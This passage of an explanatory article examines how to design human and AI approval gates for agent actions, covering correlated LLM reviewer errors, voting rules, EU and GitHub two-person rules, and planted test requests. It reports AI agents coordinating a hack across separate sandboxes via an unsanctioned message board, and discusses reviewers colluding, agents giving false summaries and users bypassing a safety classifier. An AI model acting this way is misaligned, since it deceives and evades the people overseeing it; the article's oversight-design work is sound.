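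We don't know whether nine models would also count as two when approving commands. Kohli warns that overlap may differ in tasks such as code review. A model that can look up who owns a pod can correct a mistaken guess, which the models judging sentences couldn't do. But nobody was trying to deceive those models, and a false summary could make reviewers' errors overlap much more.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

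*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger set of answers, from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

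The 60% doesn't measure how often two reviewers would both approve a harmful action. A reviewer can only approve or reject, so two reviewers who are both wrong about a request always agree, and for a gate we need to know how often that happens. But two models that choose the same wrong answer from several options probably share a misconception, and shared misconceptions could make them approve the same harmful actions.

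More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Part of the explanation may be harmless, since a strong model misses mainly the hardest questions, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

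This is still a problem for anyone building a panel, because the obvious choice is the best model from each company, and those may be the least independent. Newer models are more capable than the ones these studies tested, so their errors may overlap even more, but we would need new measurements to know.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

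A reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the agent. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. A grader that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct. In one example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%. If a company's agent and reviewer run on related models, the reviewer may approve the mistakes that the agent tends to make.

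### When every reviewer is too willing to approve

Voting has another problem if all the reviewers lean towards approval. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked AI-written feedback to students on their faulty Python programs. Human experts had already labelled the feedback as valid or invalid.

Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a model could accept nearly everything and still look accurate. The same is true of an approver when harmful requests are rare.

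The table shows how much invalid feedback the panel rejected under different voting rules. For comparison, the middle column shows what 14 independent reviewers would reject if each caught 25%.

| Objections needed to reject | Independent reviewers | The 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Seven (majority approval) | 4% | 19% |
| Four | 48% | 31% |
| One (joint approval) | 98% | At most 71% to 74% |

The overlap helped majority approval. When each reviewer misses most of the bad outputs, a majority of seven independent reviewers will rarely object to the same one. Models with similar judgement are more likely to object together. But overlap hurts when a few objections are enough to block an output, because it leaves more bad outputs with no objections.

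Somewhere between 26% and 29% of the invalid feedback (the paper gives both figures) was not rejected by any of the 14 models. No voting rule can block this feedback without also blocking valid feedback that received the same votes. Requiring all 14 models to approve would catch the rest of the invalid feedback, but it could also block up to 42% of the valid feedback, because the models unanimously accepted only about 58% of it. A rule that required four objections to block feedback blocked only 4.5% of the valid feedback.

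Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of four objections because it gave the best estimate of how much of each model's feedback was valid. Someone protecting a computing cluster might require fewer objections and accept more false blocks. The paper also offers a statistical correction that estimates the overall share of bad outputs more accurately, but it doesn't identify which outputs are bad, so a gate can't use it to stop a particular command.

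Changing the reviewers may therefore help more than changing the voting rule. Anthropic's classifier, with its deliberately strict first filter, caught far more than these models, though dangerous commands may be easier to recognise than bad programming advice. Stricter reviewers also wrongly block more. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other model, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

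### Can a better voting rule recover the lost information?

A rule that accounts for the overlap between AI judges can do better than a simple majority. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a physics model of how neighbouring magnets influence each other to describe which judges tend to vote together. If two judges nearly always agree, their agreement counts for less.

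How much reviewers agree can also be informative, whichever way they vote. Suppose reviewers split about evenly on harmless commands but vote unanimously on harmful ones, with approval and refusal equally likely. Each reviewer then approves half the commands of either kind, so neither a single vote nor the direction of the majority helps distinguish them. But a unanimous vote suggests that the command is harmful, even if every reviewer approved it. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in a similar case, a rule that uses this pattern becomes almost perfectly accurate as the number of judges grows, while methods that assume independence never improve.

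They also tested the approach on real tasks with six AI judges.

| Task | Simple majority | Rule that models the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 79% |
| Is a summary factually correct? | 60% | 68% |

*CARE*, another 2026 method, models causes that several judges' errors may share, such as a preference for long answers.

Kohli was more pessimistic, finding that established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to overlapping errors. But those methods don't model the overlap. A method that does model it recovered about 21% on one test but did worse than a simple majority vote on another. Kohli's conclusion that the voting method isn't the bottleneck therefore seems too strong, though better methods may not work reliably. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared their rule with majority votes, not with the best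 single judge, so their results don't show that a panel is better than one good model.

Modelling the overlap also takes a lot of data. The best results came from 1,000 to 3,000 past cases, which didn't need to be labelled first. In the toxicity and summary tests, about half the cases were of each kind, but if only 1% of an agent's requests are harmful, 3,000 past requests include about 30 harmful ones. That is very few for the most flexible version, which has to estimate how each of the 15 pairs among six reviewers behaves on harmful requests.

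The model must also fit the way reviewers vote, and future requests must resemble past ones. An attacker who finds a new way to fool every reviewer could produce a pattern of votes that has always meant "harmless". Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend testing for overlap first and checking the results on a small set of labelled cases.

### Shared mistakes and coordination

Reviewers can make the same mistake without any contact. They can also coordinate by exchanging information or following a common plan, such as approving each other's requests. Low correlation between their errors on a test doesn't rule out coordination, since models could make independent mistakes on test questions and still work together when they have something to gain.

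Running reviewers separately prevents them from communicating only if the separation works. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board over one week in July, although they were running in separate sandboxes, environments meant to restrict what each could reach. The incident shows that a company can't assume its reviewers are independent just because it tried to isolate them. It isn't evidence that AI reviewers collude, since these agents weren't reviewing anything.

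Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* points out that nobody has verified that AI overseers are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to keep AI systems safe even if they try to undermine oversight, therefore includes monitoring stronger models with a combination of scarce human review and weaker but more trusted models.

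## How should approvals be arranged so that a second reviewer helps?

Many organisations require a second reviewer for some decisions, but few of their rules specify how that person should check. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, which covers remote biometric identification, is more specific than most. These systems recognise people without their active involvement, for example by comparing a face on CCTV with a database of photographs.

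The European Commission's *Article 14* bars users of a remote biometric identification system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This joint approval guards only against mistaken identifications, because nobody has to double-check cases where the system failed to recognise someone.

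Police, border, migration and asylum authorities can be exempt, but only where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. Some face recognition also falls outside the rule. The European Commission gives the example of a camera used at a stadium entrance to spot banned visitors. It doesn't count as remote, because visitors have to step in front of it.

The rule was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not change the wording of Article 14.

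Article 14(5) requires two checks, not just two signatures, but it doesn't clearly require the second person to check without seeing the first one's answer. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage in the law (available from the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that automatic records of the two verifications could be enough. According to the European Commission, the logs must identify the people who verified each match, so that each of them is accountable. But a log with two names doesn't show whether the second person had already seen the first one's answer. Both people may also be comparing the same blurry picture with the same photograph.

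### Who may approve a change made by an AI?

An engineer who asks an AI agent to write code is partly its author and shouldn't be its only reviewer. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a project requires approvals, GitHub doesn't count one from the person who asked Copilot, its programming agent, to make the change, so someone else must approve it. But this rule doesn't ensure that the second review is independent, because the other reviewer can read everyone's comments before looking at the code.

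GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, can count towards the number required for a pull request (a proposed code change). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. If someone changes the code after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

A team that requires two approvals and lets Copilot's approval count as one may end up with one human reviewer instead of two. That could be an improvement if Copilot catches more than the person it replaces. It is riskier when Copilot also wrote the code, since related models tend to make the same mistakes, and the announcement doesn't rule out Copilot approving its own code. Even with the option off, every Copilot review now shows whether Copilot considers the change ready to approve. Anyone who reads that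 before reading the code is doing a second review with Copilot's verdict already in mind.

*'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, following several outages. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, and that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might have known the advice was bad, but one who checked it against the same wiki would have approved it.

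NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before releasing a change. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the reset applied to all changes, not only AI-assisted ones.

Amazon confirms that it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after an outage in December 2025, which it blamed on a misconfigured role and not on AI. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an AI agent. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the peer has to check anything or just agree.

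AI companies also use two-person rules to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy it. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to the weights among its measures. A second signature is more useful here than it is for code, because the main danger is theft by one insider or through one stolen account, while catching a subtle mistake in a command takes more than a signature.

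### What should each reviewer see, and when?

Suppose two engineers must both approve an agent's request to kill processes across two thousand pods. Each should receive the exact command, the user's original instruction, and a list of the affected pods and their owners from the cluster's own records. Each should then record a verdict and a reason before seeing the agent's explanation, the automated check's result or the other engineer's verdict. If either engineer later changes their answer, the system should keep both versions so that the company can find out how often reviewers give way to each other.

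Accurate information about the environment can help a reviewer a lot. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened Claude Code's automated check, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

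Laboratory studies suggest that hiding the first reviewer's verdict keeps the second reviewer making an effort, but it may also lead them to wrongly block more actions. Cymek cites a study of mammograms in which second readers found marginally more cancers, and raised slightly more false alarms, when they could not see the first reading. Cymek adds that when a first inspector marks a suspicious spot, the second can easily check that spot and pay less attention to the rest of the image. Similarly, an engineer who receives a list of 2,000 pods with three highlighted may pay less attention to the others.

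The two engineers could also use different evidence. One might consult the cluster's records while the other asks the pods' owners. Each might catch fewer problems than with both sources, but they would be less likely to make the same mistake. If two reviewers each caught 70% of problems and using separate evidence reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to zero, each reviewer's catch rate could fall to about 56% before the pair caught fewer problems than they did with shared evidence.

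Both reviewers should answer every question, because splitting the questions between them is much less safe. If one engineer checks only whether the pods are idle and the other checks only whether the user authorised the clean-up, each question has a single reviewer.

Asking for approval of the whole clean-up plan at once may also help, since users reject plans far more often than individual prompts. The approval should cover only the pods listed in the plan, and it should lapse if the agent adds another, as a GitHub approval does when someone changes the code.

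### What if the reviewers disagree, or one is away?

Under joint approval, either reviewer's objection blocks the action, but somebody will usually want to appeal. If an equally able third reviewer settles each disagreement, the rule becomes majority approval, which catches fewer harmful actions than joint approval but blocks far fewer harmless ones. Allowing appeals is therefore reasonable when a wrongly approved action would do little harm and false blocks are a nuisance.

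For the process kill, it would be better to settle the disagreement with evidence. If the objector says some pods belong to another team, somebody can ask that team. The command stays blocked until the answer arrives, and the objector decides whether the answer resolves the objection. If both engineers write down their reasons before discussing them, it is harder for a senior colleague to talk a junior one out of a correct objection.

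The request should go to two named people rather than a team, because naming one reviewer made code reviews faster at Meta. The record should show which engineer gave each verdict and why. People loafed less in the laboratory when they expected individual feedback, and a company can give useful feedback only if it knows who missed what.

Absence is a bigger problem for a pair than for a single approver. If each reviewer independently has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the chance that both do is 81%. With a pool of five such engineers, the chance that at least two answer within an hour is more than 99.9%. So the company could name two reviewers and replace anyone who doesn't reply with someone else from the pool.

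The substitute should replace a reviewer only if that reviewer hasn't responded, never because they objected. Otherwise the agent, or an engineer in a hurry, could keep asking until two people said yes. If any two approvals out of five were enough, reviewers who each catch 70% of harmful actions would together catch only 53%.

When nobody can answer, the agent can do other work. Anthropic reports that Nuro, a self-driving car company, runs research agents overnight and has their finished code changes ready for review by morning. The process kill could also wait for review, unless the processes were causing damage. For emergencies, the company could let one named person approve certain listed actions alone and have a second person review the decision afterwards. The list should be short because an attacker could try to disguise an ordinary request as an emergency.

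### Planted requests

Reviewers at an approval gate rarely see a harmful request, so it is hard for them to stay alert and hard for anyone else to tell whether they are. Airport screeners have the same problem because they rarely see a gun or knife. Airports address this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds or fails to, the software reveals that the weapon was fake and records whether the screener caught it.

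One purpose of fake threat images is to make threats seem more common. Cymek describes the images as a way to increase the detection of real threats. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools among overlapping objects missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The other purpose is to measure each screener. Nobody knows how many real weapons a screener misses, but the software can count the fake ones missed because it records each one it inserts.

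A company could plant harmful requests at its approval gate in the same way. Anthropic did this only once with each tester, but a company could do it all year. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are harmful, adding 40 planted ones raises the share of harmful requests that reviewers see from 1% to nearly 5%.

Planted requests also give reviewers a personal reason to read carefully. In the earlier example, a careful reading took five minutes and was worth about five minutes to a selfish reviewer working alone. With a partner who catches 70% of harmful requests, it is worth only 1.5 minutes, because the partner will usually prevent the disaster anyway. But if a reviewer misses a planted request, the miss stays on their record even when the partner catches it. If reviewers would give up three hours to avoid one such miss, the 40 planted requests add about seven minutes to the value of reading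 each request, which makes careful reading worthwhile again.

Forty planted requests give only a rough measurement. A reviewer who catches 28 of them has an estimated catch rate of 70%, but the true rate could easily be between 55% and 82%. That is precise enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to rank two decent reviewers. Measuring how often two reviewers miss the same requests takes even more data. If two reviewers with 70% catch rates receive the same 40 requests, about four should get past both of them with independent errors and about eight with an error correlation of 0.5, and chance could often hide that difference.

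At five minutes each, the 40 requests would take each reviewer more than three hours. Reviewers may also block more harmless requests. Wolfe's later work suggests that when targets are rare, people miss them partly because they become reluctant to report anything, so making targets seem common should lead people to report more harmless items too. Reviewers may also resent the tests or warn each other about them. Worse, they may assume that a real attack is only a test. The system should therefore reveal a planted request as soon as the reviewer has answered, and anyone who refuses a request should report it without waiting to learn whether it was a test.

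The planted requests must also resemble the dangerous requests that reviewers need to catch. If every planted request is an obviously destructive command, reviewers can score well by looking only for those. Some should include a summary that describes busy pods as idle, along with records that show otherwise, to identify reviewers who rely on the summary.

### One request under three designs

The process-kill request could go to any of these:

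- **An accountable approver with an automated check.** One named engineer and a classifier must both allow the command.
- **A blind pair.** Two engineers review the command separately, and both must approve.
- **A group of five.** Any one of five engineers can approve, and objections don't block the command.

The table assumes that each engineer catches 70% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones. The classifier catches 89% and wrongly blocks 0.4%, as in Anthropic's tests. The agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and each human review takes five minutes. These figures are illustrative because nobody has tested the three designs against each other.

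| | Approver with automated check | Blind pair | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate when everyone is honest | 92–97% | 81–91% | 17% |
| Catch rate with one corrupt approver | 89%, or 0% if the approver can bypass the check | 70% | 0% |
| Catch rate when a false display fools every engineer | Up to 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 990 | 53 | 73–97 | Almost none |
| Time spent reviewing | 82 hours | 167 hours | 89 hours |
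| Enough answers within an hour | 90% | 81% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose a tired engineer doesn't notice that some of the pods belong to another team. The classifier examines the command no matter how tired the engineer is. If its errors were independent of the engineer's, the two would catch 97% of harmful requests. But in Anthropic's study, testers caught dangerous commands the classifier had missed only about 38% as often as they caught dangerous commands in general. If the same were true here, the two would catch 92%.

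In the blind pair, the tired engineer's colleague has a 70% chance of noticing the problem if their errors are independent, and a 35% chance if the correlation is 0.5. In the group of five, the tired engineer's approval is enough to let a command through, so the group stops a harmful command only if all five object. This happens 17% of the time if their errors are independent. The figure rises if their errors overlap, but not above the 70% that one engineer would catch alone.

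**A corrupt approver.** Suppose somebody has bribed an engineer to let the command through. The classifier helps only if the engineer can't get around it. In Claude Code, the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending secret data outside the company, and companies can add their own rules. But Anthropic says a user can still run such an action by leaving auto mode or typing the command by hand. A company worried about corruption would have to block both options for the approver.

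The blind pair is more robust, because the honest engineer still catches 70% of harmful requests and doesn't know what the corrupt one decided. If the system picks the pair at random from a pool, the corrupt engineer can't arrange to work with a friend. The group of five is the easiest to corrupt, because bribing any one member is enough.

Suppose the agent's summary describes the pods as idle when they are running another team's training jobs. Two engineers who rely on the summary will both approve, even if their checks are blind. In the group of five, one engineer might own some of the pods and know that the summary is false, but their objection wouldn't block the command.

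Anthropic's classifier doesn't read the agent's own messages, so the false summary can't mislead it directly, and it might still catch as many as 89% of such commands. If the cluster's records are also wrong, the classifier and all the engineers may fail together, whichever design the company uses, and somebody would then have to ask the pods' owners.

The blind pair takes about twice as much staff time as the single approver and blocks 20 to 44 more harmless requests. The group of five is the fastest, which is probably why teams choose it for routine releases. It takes 89 hours, assuming that engineers look at each request one at a time and stop at the first approval. If all five read every request before anyone answered, the group would take 417 hours and still catch only 17% of the harmful requests.

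A company could also combine the designs, with an approver and an automated check for every request and a blind second reviewer only for irreversible ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests are irreversible, including all 10 harmful ones. The second reviewer would spend about four hours on these 50 and block about two more harmless requests. If errors were independent, the catch rate for those requests would rise from 97% to 99%. It would rise less if the errors overlapped, so the second reviewer should come from the team whose work the command would destroy and check the request against that team's own records.
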